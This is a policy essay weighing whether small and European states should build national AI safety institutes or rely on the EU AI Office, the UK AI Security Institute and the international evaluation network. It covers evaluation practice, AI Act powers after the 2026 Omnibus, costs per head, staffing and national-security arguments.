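# Should small and European states found their own AI safety institutes or rely on the EU AI Office and existing institutes?

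## What AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office do

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI models. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. The term here includes institutes that have since replaced "safety" in their names with "security" or "standards". The European Union instead has the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks and be built into many products.

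Germany decided in June 2026 to found its own AI safety institute, and the Dutch cabinet is examining the idea. A smaller state can also leave testing to the AI Office and the British and American institutes, or set up a joint body with its neighbours. Which option makes sense depends a good deal on what an institute does and how much work European law leaves to national bodies.

### Functions

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as variants of one model. All three belong to government, do technical work and concentrate on the safety of advanced AI, leaving the rest of AI policy to other departments. They can test, research and advise, but their mandate is non-regulatory, so they cannot fine a company or order it to do anything.

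Testing is central to the work. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluations cover risks such as models helping with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. Araujo and colleagues group three functions around evaluations: research, standards and cooperation.

The institutes need research because nobody has settled how to test these models well. After a meeting of institutes in San Diego, the British institute, AISI, wrote that evaluators agree on the need to test AI systems as well as models, but have no settled best practice for doing it. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is the product around it, with its instructions, filters, tools and user interface. The same model can behave well in one system and badly in another. The law also distinguishes between models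 and systems.

Standards work means writing down how to run a test so that others can run it the same way. Japan and the United States issue such procedures as guidance, while the AI Office's standards feed into binding regulation. Advice is closest to what Araujo and colleagues call cooperation, in which institutes connect government, industry and the public. An institute can explain to a minister or a cybersecurity agency what a test result means for them, and talk to foreign institutes as a technical equal.

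An institute need not perform all of these functions. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed only research for Singapore's centre, but evaluations, research and international coordination for the British institute. Budgets and staffing also varied widely. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while its American counterpart had $10 million and about a dozen staff. A government that wants an AI safety institute therefore still has to decide what it will do and how large it will be.

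The same paper lists complaints that analysts had made by then. Some thought the institutes were too narrow, some saw overlap with existing standards bodies, and others worried that closeness to industry might make the institutes less impartial. The last worry follows almost directly from the institutes' lack of powers, since an institute that cannot demand access to a model has to stay on good terms with the company that owns it.

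### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, could help an attacker break into computer networks.

To test a model, an institute with a non-regulatory mandate first has to ask the developer for access. If the developer lets it test the model before the public can use it, the institute has pre-release access. Otherwise it waits for the release and pays like any other customer, usually for an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). It then gets the public version, with the developer's safeguards switched on, when attackers can get it too.

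The institute then has to decide what it wants to learn from the test. The international network of institutes completed its first guidance on good practice in 2026, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes. The guidance covers the objective of the test and the choice of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. INESIA, the French institute, recommends that before setting the objective, testers establish which decision the result will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. In the example, the decision might be whether to warn the operators of the power grid. If the government would send the warning whatever the score, the test is unnecessary. INESIA also recommends starting with a light, quick test to see whether any signal justifies a deeper one.

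Much of the skill in testing lies in elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model given one plain question may fail at a task it would complete with hacking tools, more computing time and ten attempts. Testers therefore adjust the instructions and tools and rerun the test several times. A low score after little effort is weak evidence that the model can't do the task, because a real attacker will try harder.

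During the runs, the testers hold settings constant, such as how much computation the model may use on an answer, and fix the scoring criteria, so that their figures can be compared with another laboratory's. They also keep logs and read them, because a run can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, such as a crash in the simulated network or a scoring script that missed a correct answer. For tests of whole systems, Singapore's institute advises using realistic test environments, scoring with a mix of fixed rules, language models and people, and examining how the system reached a result as well as the result itself.

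An evaluation ends with a report. Canada's institute argued in a paper for the network that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but should practise "selective disclosure". They would withhold test material on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber hazards, and the details of jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards). Publishing these would help people who want to misuse a model, and would spoil the test for later models, which might learn the answers in training. The argument is sound, and it means that a government relying on others' evaluations needs a confidential arrangement with whoever ran the test if it wants the sensitive parts left out of the public report.

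### The existing institutes and their network

The table covers the seven jurisdictions in the survey by Araujo and colleagues, with each body under the name it uses in October 2026.

| Body | Host | Founded | Legal form | Regulatory powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2023 | Unit of a ministry | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST, the federal standards agency | 2023 | Unit of an agency | None |
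| Japan AI Safety Institute | Set up under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | 2024 | Government body | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | 2024 | Part of the Commission | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre | 2024 | Existing public centre with a new task | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal government | 2024 | Government body | None |
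| INESIA, France | French state | 2025 | Grouping of existing public bodies | None |

Cooperation among these bodies goes back to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. In this political declaration, which has no legal force, they promised to work towards compatible testing methods and an international network. Germany and Italy signed although neither had an institute.

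The network followed in November 2024, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, and was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After talks in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CADE interprets the new name as a shift towards rigorous, comparable measurement and away from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks.

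AISI lists ten members of the network as of mid-2026. Three are in Europe (the United Kingdom, France and the European Union itself), two in North America (the United States and Canada), four in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia) and one in Africa (Kenya). France is the only EU country with its own seat, and the other 26, including Germany and Italy, take part only through the EU's. Norway and Switzerland are not members, although Singapore is, with a population about the size of Denmark's. Members also use the network for more than scientific work. NIST (2026) announced that CAISI would use it to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science.

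### Who may do what under the AI Act

A national institute inside the European Union would have to fit around an existing division of labour. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls it a hybrid enforcement model, in which the Commission and the member states share the work. Roughly, the Commission deals with AI models and national authorities deal with AI systems, though the boundary has changed in 2026.

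Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" Chapter V, which covers general-purpose AI models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal's *Article 88* reproduces the text). A Danish or Portuguese regulator therefore cannot open its own case under Chapter V against a model's developer, but Article 88(2) lets it ask the Commission to act when its own tasks require it.

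Chapter V places its strictest duties on providers of models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, significantly affects the Union market and can spread at scale. These providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

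The AI Office's power to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 is the one that most resembles the work of an AI safety institute (European Commission, *Article 92*, text as of 27 July 2026). The Office may use this power if it cannot establish from a provider's documents whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at Union level. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can then request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. A provider that refuses access faces a fine under Article 101.

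Article 92 gives the AI Office a power to investigate, and no first-wave institute has a comparable power; they all depend on developers' consent. But it does not require developers to submit each new model for testing before release, or require the AI Office to test a particular model that worries a member state. How useful the power is to a small country depends on the AI Office's staff and its readiness to use it.

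The scientific panel, set up under Article 68, can prompt the AI Office to evaluate a model. Under Article 90 it can send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level, and Article 92 expressly mentions such an alert as an occasion for an evaluation. The panel has 60 independent experts, appointed for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They also advise on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models and support market surveillance, according to the Commission's description of the panel. Member states can draw on the same experts, so a small state that needs a specialist for one case can borrow one. The European Commission's *Recital 151* says this arrangement is meant to reinforce national capacities for enforcement.

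In each member state, national regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act's rules on AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, contains the current rules. Article 70 requires each member state to give its authorities enough money, equipment and permanent staff, including people with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and cybersecurity. Article 74 gives the authorities full access to the documentation and data sets behind a high-risk AI system, such as software that selects job applicants. They can also see the system's source code if other checks have failed. These powers apply only to the high-risk system and include no general right to examine the general-purpose model it is built on.

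Every EU country therefore has to employ some AI specialists, whether or not it founds an institute. Those specialists may not be able to run frontier evaluations as well, because checking the paperwork and data of a recruitment tool takes different skills from eliciting a model's ability to attack a network.

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' competences in national security, "regardless of the type of entity" to which a state gives the task. It also excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government may therefore have its intelligence service or a civilian institute study what a frontier model could do for a hostile state without EU permission. To get access to the model, however, the government still needs the developer's consent or a national law.

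These provisions appear to permit a national AI safety institute as long as it does not try to enforce Chapter V. Article 88 reserves supervision and enforcement to the Commission, and research, voluntary testing and advice are neither. Article 2(8) supports this reading because it keeps research and testing on a model outside the Act until the provider places the model on the market. For example, the Act would not regulate tests that an institute in Vienna ran on an unreleased model with the developer's agreement.

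### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments did not change Articles 2(3), 68, 88, 90 and 92. The main change to the division of powers is in Article 75, which moves work from member states to EU institutions.

The AI Office now has exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems as well as over models. The first is systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or from another company in the same group. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, while the Danish authority still supervises a recruitment tool that a Danish firm builds on an OpenAI model. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital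 Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the start of the new competence to 2 August 2026.

Parliament and Council made exceptions to the first group. National authorities remain responsible for systems in products under EU product-safety law, systems in critical infrastructure, and systems for the administration of justice. They also remain responsible for systems that law enforcement, border authorities or financial institutions provide. In these areas, each state has its own operators and emergencies to consider.

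The new Articles 75a to 75d also give the AI Office more powers over the systems it supervises. It can enter business premises, accept binding commitments, impose fines, and order a company to give access to a system and explain it. National authorities must assist the AI Office, which must give notice before it restricts a system on their market or withdraws it.

A national authority that suspects an infringement in one of these systems can no longer deal with it alone. It sends the AI Office a reasoned request with the facts and "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion, so somebody in the member state has to be able to produce that evidence. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and has up to four months to say whether it will act. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers in Estonian but not in English, Estonians will probably notice first, and a request backed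 by test results will be harder to turn down than one backed by a few screenshots.

Two smaller amendments affect national capacity. Any fees a member state has to pay for the scientific panel's experts now match what the Commission pays. The rules for high-risk systems, which will account for most of the national authorities' work, will apply only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Union's legislators said they delayed these rules partly because national authorities were set up late.

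### Four legal positions

An EU member state can ask more of the AI Office than other states can, but it has less freedom to replace it. It sits on the Board, can ask the Commission to use its powers over models, and can call on the panel's experts. It cannot give a national institute the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it can found one with a non-regulatory mandate, and it remains free to act as it chooses on national security.

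Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most of the Union's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Omnibus and the original Act are both labelled "Text with EEA relevance", which marks them as candidates for the EEA Agreement but does not by itself bind Norway. They bind Norway only once the EEA Joint Committee has added them to the Agreement and Norway has carried them into national law. The Committee can adapt the text when it adds a law, which matters here because someone has to exercise the Commission's exclusive powers over companies in the three countries. In other fields, the three have given such powers to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, their counterpart to the Commission. Once the Act applies in Norway, the country's position will be close to a member state's, except that it has no vote on the rules.

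Switzerland is in neither the Union nor the EEA, so the Act does not bind its authorities, but it does apply to many Swiss companies. Under Article 2(1), in Osborne Clarke's text, the Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is established, and foreign providers and deployers of systems whose output is used in the Union. The Swiss government has none of a member state's rights under the Act. It cannot file a request under Article 88, and it has no claim on the panel's experts or on what the AI Office learns from an evaluation. Unlike EU members, Switzerland could pass a law giving its own institute binding powers over general-purpose models, but it is doubtful that an American developer would open an unreleased model to inspectors for the sake of a market of nine million people.

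The AI Act treats Singapore and Switzerland alike, because Article 2(1) does not distinguish among countries outside the Union. Singapore is better placed in one respect, because it has an institute and a seat in the international network, where it helps write the testing guidance that others follow. But it has no European market law to join and no regional regulator to rely on. If it gave up its institute, it would depend on what foreign institutes chose to share and what developers chose to permit, and the AI Act would not entitle it to either.

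## The case for relying on the AI Office and existing institutes

France has an AI safety institute and Germany is building one, but most EU governments still leave frontier model testing to others. One argument for continuing to do so is that a model is the same in every country, so one good test can serve many states. Test suites and specialist teams also have high fixed costs, and few people can do the work. Each new institute may bring developers another round of requests and another standard. Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act against model providers, so a national institute in the EU that found a serious fault in a model would still have to ask the Commission to act.

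For a small state, the main reasons to rely on the AI Office and existing institutes are fixed costs and the shortage of experts, while the burden on developers is the weakest reason.

### One test for many countries

Developers generally release the same model everywhere, so a model that can plan an attack on a power grid for a user in London can do so for a user in Ljubljana, and fixing that weakness protects both places. According to Marta Granados Hernández's 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. Slovenia got the benefit of those fixes without doing any of the testing itself.

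Small states can also use what existing institutes publish. Granados Hernández writes that AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos when Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release. Within a week AISI had published a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, and any grid operator in Europe could read it. AISI also publishes its evaluation software, Inspect, so other governments can rerun or adapt its tests.

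Relying on the AI Office and existing institutes works best for testing a model's general abilities. It works less well for testing a chatbot's answers in Slovenian, or software that a Slovenian hospital has built on the model, because British testers have little reason to look at either.

Araujo and colleagues thought it plausible in 2024 that more institutes of the same kind would bring diminishing returns, because each existing one was mainly running general evaluations that weren't specific to its own country. The first institute to test a model for hacking skills may find a serious problem that the fifth only confirms. Granados Hernández lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that have founded institutes since the international network began, so a new institute now risks duplicating more work.

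The 2024 argument was a conjecture unsupported by measurements, and Araujo and colleagues didn't conclude that governments should stop founding institutes. They suggested that new ones could specialise or serve a whole region, and added that some redundancy is useful as an extra line of defence. Their argument is therefore strong against founding a small copy of AISI, but much weaker against founding an institute that does something new.

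### Fixed costs in a small state

To test whether models can attack computer networks, an institute needs simulated networks, secure computing and people who understand both hacking and language models. Testing for biological weapons risks requires different tasks and specialists. None of this costs less for a small country, and the institute has to keep updating its tests as models improve.

Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, put the funding of Britain's AISI at £66 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight* gives about the same figure, and a technical staff of more than 100. The table applies these numbers to other countries. Its third column shows the cost per resident of an institute as large as AISI, and the last two show the budget and staff a country would have if it spent as much per resident as Britain.

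| Country | Population | Cost per head of a £66m institute | Budget at the British rate | Technical staff at the British ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 84 million | £0.79 | £80m | 120 |
| United Kingdom | 69 million | £0.96 | £66m | 100 |
| Netherlands | 18 million | £3.67 | £17m | 26 |
| A state of 5.5 million | 5.5 million | £12 | £5m | 8 |
| Estonia | 1.4 million | £47 | £1.3m | 2 |

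Britain spends about £1 a head on its AI safety institute. A country of 5.5 million, roughly the size of Finland or Norway, would have to spend £12 a head to fund an institute of the same size. At the British rate, it would have about £5 million a year and eight technical staff. Eight people might do good work on one risk, but they couldn't cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems while also maintaining the software and secure computers.

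The argument hardly applies to Germany. According to Pralle and colleagues, most proposals there have ranged from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, or roughly 70 to 90 cents per person.

The calculation assumes that small states need everything AISI has, but AISI covers many risks and a newcomer could choose one. A newcomer could also use what others have already built and published, such as Inspect, instead of paying to build it again. CAISI's budget is only $10 million a year (about £7.4 million), according to Mint, so a £5 million institute in Finland would have around 70 per cent of the American budget. But CAISI is part of a large agency, NIST, and most of the leading developers are in the United States.

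Cost per head also doesn't measure benefit. A rich country can afford £12 a head, and the money would be well spent if the institute prevented one serious attack on the country's hospitals. But a small state would pay about 12 times as much per person as Britain for the same information, much of which Britain already publishes.

### Too few experts

A small state that could fund an institute would still have to recruit specialists to staff it. Pralle and colleagues cite a report by Rise, a payroll company, which found that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists had risen by 45 per cent since 2023. AISI pays more than the rest of the British civil service, but many of its staff still took a pay cut to join, according to Mint.

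A new institute may also hire staff away from the bodies its neighbours rely on. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. Had they gone to a new institute in Copenhagen instead, Denmark would have gained two experts whose work at the AI Office had served all 27 member states.

Two departures are weak evidence, and the supply of experts can grow. AISI recruited from companies, universities and safety organisations, and an institute in Copenhagen might attract Danes who would never move to London or Brussels. But a small state also needs technical staff for work that the AI Act already requires. By November 2026, 16 EU governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating a national authority to enforce the Act, according to Mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական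 բանականության հարցում* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen one, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions.

Such delays needn't come from a shortage of experts. Estonia is also late, and its digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, partly blamed the EU for amending its AI legislation in the meantime, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. Still, a government more than a year late in setting up a compulsory authority should probably finish that job before it starts a voluntary one.

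International meetings take up experts' time as well. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* lists initiatives at the G7, the United Nations, the OECD and ISO (the international standards organisation), all of which draw on the same small community of knowledgeable officials. An institute with eight technical staff that sends two abroad for a week loses a quarter of its team for that week.

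### The burden on developers

In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies couldn't be jumping through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Granados Hernández warns that if every government develops its own standards, companies could face "a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes". Several institutes might ask for access to the same model in the same month, each with its own security rules and threshold for calling a result dangerous. The developer's engineers would then have to spend time arranging access and explaining why the results differ.

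Adding testers can also increase the risk of leaks. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Oxford, points out that sharing sensitive information with more people than necessary gives attackers more ways to reach it. Developers therefore have good reason to limit the number of testers for an unreleased model.

Both complaints have limits. Meta had an interest in dealing with fewer governments, and Granados Hernández, who writes in her own name, is a Google Public Policy Fellow. More importantly, a non-regulatory institute can only ask for access. Developers can refuse requests they consider pointless, so the requests hardly burden them, although refusals are a problem for the institute. The complaints apply more strongly to governments that make testing compulsory or put incompatible standards into law.

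Parts of the industry want more institutes. Bitkom, a German digital industry association, wants Germany's institute to follow the British model as closely as possible, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Mohanty (2024), writing about India for the Carnegie Endowment, expected the private sector to support a national institute. He thought national testing capacity could counteract burdensome regulation and promote interoperability, meaning that one country's methods and results also work in another.

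A new institute also does not have to produce a new standard. Fort (2024) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that institutes can keep separate international standards efforts consistent, because they combine technical expertise with government backing and already work with one another. An institute that adopts the international network's methods would add little to the patchwork of standards, whatever its other drawbacks.

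### Enforcement in Brussels

The Commission can compel providers, which a national institute could only advise. A provider that denies the Commission access to a model, or ignores its orders, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The AI Office also does some of the work of an institute. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, expected the Office's safety unit to take on responsibilities similar to those of the British and American institutes, alongside its main job as a regulator. EU governments already pay for that unit through the Union's budget.

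This is a good reason not to found a national institute in the hope of disciplining OpenAI. But the first-wave institutes have no enforcement powers either, and their governments founded them to learn about risks. The argument also doesn't apply outside the EU and the EEA.

### Who argues for reliance

Politicians and researchers usually argue for only part of this case. Granados Hernández comes closest to making all of it. She concludes that London is, for now, the best place for an independent review of a dangerous model. But she also thinks national institutes can contribute security information that developers don't have, and she doesn't tell small states to stay out of testing. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told her he was sceptical that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

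Pakosta would like a central EU authority, rather than Estonia, to oversee AI. But she is referring to supervision under the AI Act, and a government could leave all of that to the EU and still found an institute to study frontier models. Her prime minister, Kristen Michal, said in November 2026 that no country could shape the future of AI alone, according to ERR News' *Estonian PM*, but he also called for domestic capabilities.

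The Dutch economics ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering (2025) told its minister that the country's limited scale made close cooperation with others necessary. The note was about strengthening Dutch autonomy in AI generally. The cabinet has since begun to consider a Dutch institute.

In a joint letter, Finland and Estonia have asked for EU-level measures to deal with serious AI incidents and for an independent European capacity to assess the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. The two governments evidently see a European solution as the natural one, but their request implies that they don't think the AI Office already provides it.

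### Dividing the work between London and Brussels

A government that relies on both AISI and the AI Office has an interest in how the two work together. If they run the same tests, the government gains little from using both. If each leaves a risk for the other to handle, the government may get no warning of it. Thurnherr and colleagues propose four levels of engagement and suggest which tasks belong at each.

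| Level | How the two bodies work | When it suits them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | They solve a problem together | The work isn't sensitive, and it is urgent or too large for one body | Joint tests of models after release |
| Coordination | Each adjusts its own work to fit the other's | Their strengths differ and their results must be compatible | Agreeing who evaluates which systems |
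| Communication | They exchange information without expecting the other to act on it | Both gain from shared knowledge | Telling each other about reported incidents |
| Separation | Each acts alone | The material is sensitive, joint work costs too much, or priorities differ | Tests that use national security information |

Thurnherr and colleagues sketch how AISI and the AI Office could divide the work. AISI might lead on new evaluation methods, frontier capabilities and open-source testing tools. The AI Office might concentrate on standardising evaluations, building them into regulation and supporting outside organisations that develop them. AISI's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could then help the AI Office, and help providers show that they comply with the AI Act. The brief suggests that the two bodies start with a memorandum of understanding.

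Mutual recognition of evaluation results, which the brief lists under collaboration, would help small states most. If the AI Office accepted a British finding about a dangerous capability, it could start from that finding instead of repeating the test, and Finland would benefit from both British expertise and European enforcement. But the brief sets out possibilities and leaves the details to policymakers. When it appeared in March 2025, AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none, so much of the proposed cooperation depended on work the AI Office had not yet begun.

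As the last row of the table shows, Thurnherr and colleagues would keep pre-release tests on sensitive national security threats separate even between AISI and the AI Office. A third country that relies on others and has no testers of its own can hardly expect to see more of those results than the AI Office does.

### What active reliance consists of

A government can rely on others passively, by reading what they publish, or actively, by funding part of their work and placing its own staff with them. Active reliance still requires a few technically competent officials at home who can read evaluations, judge how reliable they are and advise ministers on how to respond.

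Secondments are probably the most useful part. The government pays an expert's salary while that person works at the AI Office or a foreign institute, and the expert returns after a year or two with experience that published reports don't provide. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that AISI and the AI Office jointly fund researchers who rotate between them, and that the wider international network could take part. The host gains an extra staff member but may exclude them from the most sensitive tests.

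A government can also put forward researchers for the AI Act's scientific panel, though the Commission selects the members. Members are independent, so a Finnish member wouldn't represent Finland. But Finland would have someone who understands how the panel decides that a model warrants an alert and who can explain the process at home, within the limits of confidentiality.

A small state can use grants to existing research programmes to pay for tests that matter to it without hiring a whole team. For example, it could fund a set of Estonian or Slovenian tasks that run on Inspect. It could also support specialised evaluators such as METR in Berkeley, which tests whether models can replicate autonomously, or Apollo Research in London, which studies deceptive behaviour in models.

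Bilateral agreements should settle what the state gets in return, including which reports the partner will share, how quickly, who may read them and whom to call in an emergency. Thurnherr and colleagues mention AISI's memoranda with the American and Singaporean institutes as examples. Those agreements were between institutes, so they don't show that a state without one could get the same terms.

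EU members can also press for stronger common arrangements. Calea Europeană reports that Hungary has proposed a network of national contact points for cases in which a provider loses control of a model, and a team of independent evaluators who have already passed security checks. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that EU leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. A government that intends to rely on the AI Office could use the meeting to ask for more staff there. Small states can also influence technical standards without founding an institute. Fort notes that national delegations have equal votes in ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC.

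None of this is very expensive. If a secondee costs £150,000 a year, including travel and housing, a state of 5.5 million people that spent as much per person as Britain does could send ten abroad for £1.5 million and have £3.5 million left for grants and for its officials at home.

### The free-riding objection

British taxpayers could fairly ask why they should pay for tests that protect everyone else. If every government waited for another to do the testing, nobody would do it. Even if one or two went ahead, they would choose tests to suit their own needs and spend less than the results are worth to the world.

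A new national institute doesn't necessarily solve the free-riding problem. AISI bears almost no extra cost when Finnish officials read its report, and it would gain little if Finland spent £5 million repeating tests whose results are already public. That money would add about 8 per cent to AISI's budget, or pay for tests that no institute has yet run. EU members can't fairly be accused of free-riding on the AI Office, since they finance it. The accusation is fair when a government uses British and American results for years without contributing money or people.

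Even if a state paid its share of the funding, AISI would still choose which models to test, and the British government would still decide who may read the confidential findings. The state would have a better claim to be told about a danger, but in a crisis it would have to wait for the British government to contact it.

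## The case for a national institute

In 2026, the German government at first had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that had found security flaws in various programs, some of them decades old, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. In June, Germany's National Security Council decided to found an institute.

Supporters of a national institute argue that each state is responsible for its own national security and can't pass that duty to the EU. The AI Act deals with risks to the Union market, and a danger to a single country may not count as one. In their view, ministers also need advisers who are cleared to read secret intelligence as well as test results, and a government with no experts of its own has to take foreign institutes and AI companies at their word.

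These points are largely right, but they show only that a government needs some AI experts of its own. A handful of people in an existing agency could meet most of that need. A separate institute makes sense for a state that also wants to test frontier models itself across several risks, which Germany can afford but most small states can't.

### National security and the Union market

Pralle and colleagues point out that each member state remains responsible for its own national security, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the Union as a whole. They add that the Act's definition of systemic risk is based on the Union market, not on any one country's exposure.

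Suppose a new model is unusually good at attacking the control software of a make of water pump that only Irish utilities use. The Irish government would want to know at once, but the AI Office, which has to choose what to examine on behalf of 27 countries, could reasonably put other work first.

The gap is narrower than the definition suggests. A model that can break into Irish pumps can probably break into other industrial equipment too, so the AI Office would have its own reasons to examine it. But the Office might not test the model on Irish pumps. Ireland would need someone who knows which software its utilities run and someone who can turn that knowledge into a test. The first person probably already works in the national cybersecurity agency, and the agency could hire the second without a new institute.

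Pralle and colleagues identify another gap, in the oversight of specialised models. Genome language models learn from DNA sequences and could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but they may fall outside the Act's rules because they aren't general-purpose models. Pralle and colleagues therefore want the German institute to cover them. This is a good reason for some public body to test such models, but a weaker reason for every state to do so, because the gap is the same across the EU.

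A state's responsibility for national security also doesn't determine how it should provide that security. Governments are responsible for defence, but they buy aircraft abroad and rely on allies' intelligence. A Danish minister remains answerable for the country's power grid no matter who tested an AI model used to attack it.

Allies may not share everything they know about AI models, however. The Decoder describes the leading developers as closely tied to their home governments, and mentions reports that Anthropic sends engineers to help the American government deploy models, including for offensive operations. A government that uses a model to attack others' networks has a reason to keep quiet about what the model can do. I think this is the best argument against depending entirely on friendly states. A German institute would remove that dependence, but it would still need the consent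 of the same American companies to test their unreleased models.

The threat from AI-assisted cyberattacks is well documented. In November 2026, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), rated the danger to IT security as "tense to critical" for the first time, according to Deutschlandfunk's *BSI-Lagebericht* (2026). The BSI's annual report describes criminals and states using AI to find weaknesses automatically, and the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said that defenders had less and less time to close them. News reports the same day said the European Commission had confirmed that it had suffered a cyberattack in which the attackers used AI.

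But the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, also said that many organisations overestimate their security and make things far too easy for attackers. Those organisations need to fix known weaknesses faster, whichever model comes out next. A small government with €5 million to spend on this threat might protect more people by helping hospitals update their software than by measuring exactly how well a new model could attack them.

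### Advisers who may see secrets

A government needs its own adviser who understands AI evaluations and has security clearance. If its intelligence service learned that a hostile group was trying to enter a hospital chain's network, the government would want to know whether a commercially available model would help the group succeed. That depends on both the model's abilities and the hospitals' defences. A British expert could advise on the model, but the government might be unwilling to show that expert the intelligence.

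The two most detailed German proposals both provide for access to classified material, but not at first. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry association, calls for a law giving the institute this access in the medium term. Kira's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a lobby-register entry by a non-profit centre that studies AI risks, also recommends it as a later step. Both would set the institute up as a state-owned company, outside the ministries and agencies that handle secrets every day.

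Under these plans, a new institute would start with less access to secret material than existing agencies have. A government worried mainly about a lack of advisers with security clearance could fix this sooner by hiring AI specialists into its cybersecurity agency or intelligence service.

An institute that does both open and secret work could keep better experts than a body that works only in secret, if the law lets it handle secret material. Bitkom wants the institute's researchers to publish at leading conferences, as AISI's do, because a scientific reputation attracts good people. Specialists who work only on secret material can't build such a reputation and may lose touch with a field that changes every few months.

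### Judging other people's tests

Bitkom says that the German government doesn't know in enough detail what frontier models can do and how they affect the country. It wants the institute to write regular reports for the Chancellery, the National Security Council and the interior, defence and digital ministries. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) suggests that the institute could also advise German authorities on how to challenge assessments by AI companies or foreign institutes.

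Governments need people who can interpret test results, even if more results are published. If a model failed to break into a simulated company network in a published test, the minister's adviser should ask how many attempts the testers allowed, which tools they gave the model, and whether the network resembled any in the adviser's country. People who have run such tests know to ask these questions and notice when a report leaves out the answers.

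A team of five or six could stay in practice without a large laboratory. With Inspect and paid access to public models, it could repeat published tests and learn where they go wrong. It could also add its own tasks, such as attacks on software that the country's hospitals use.

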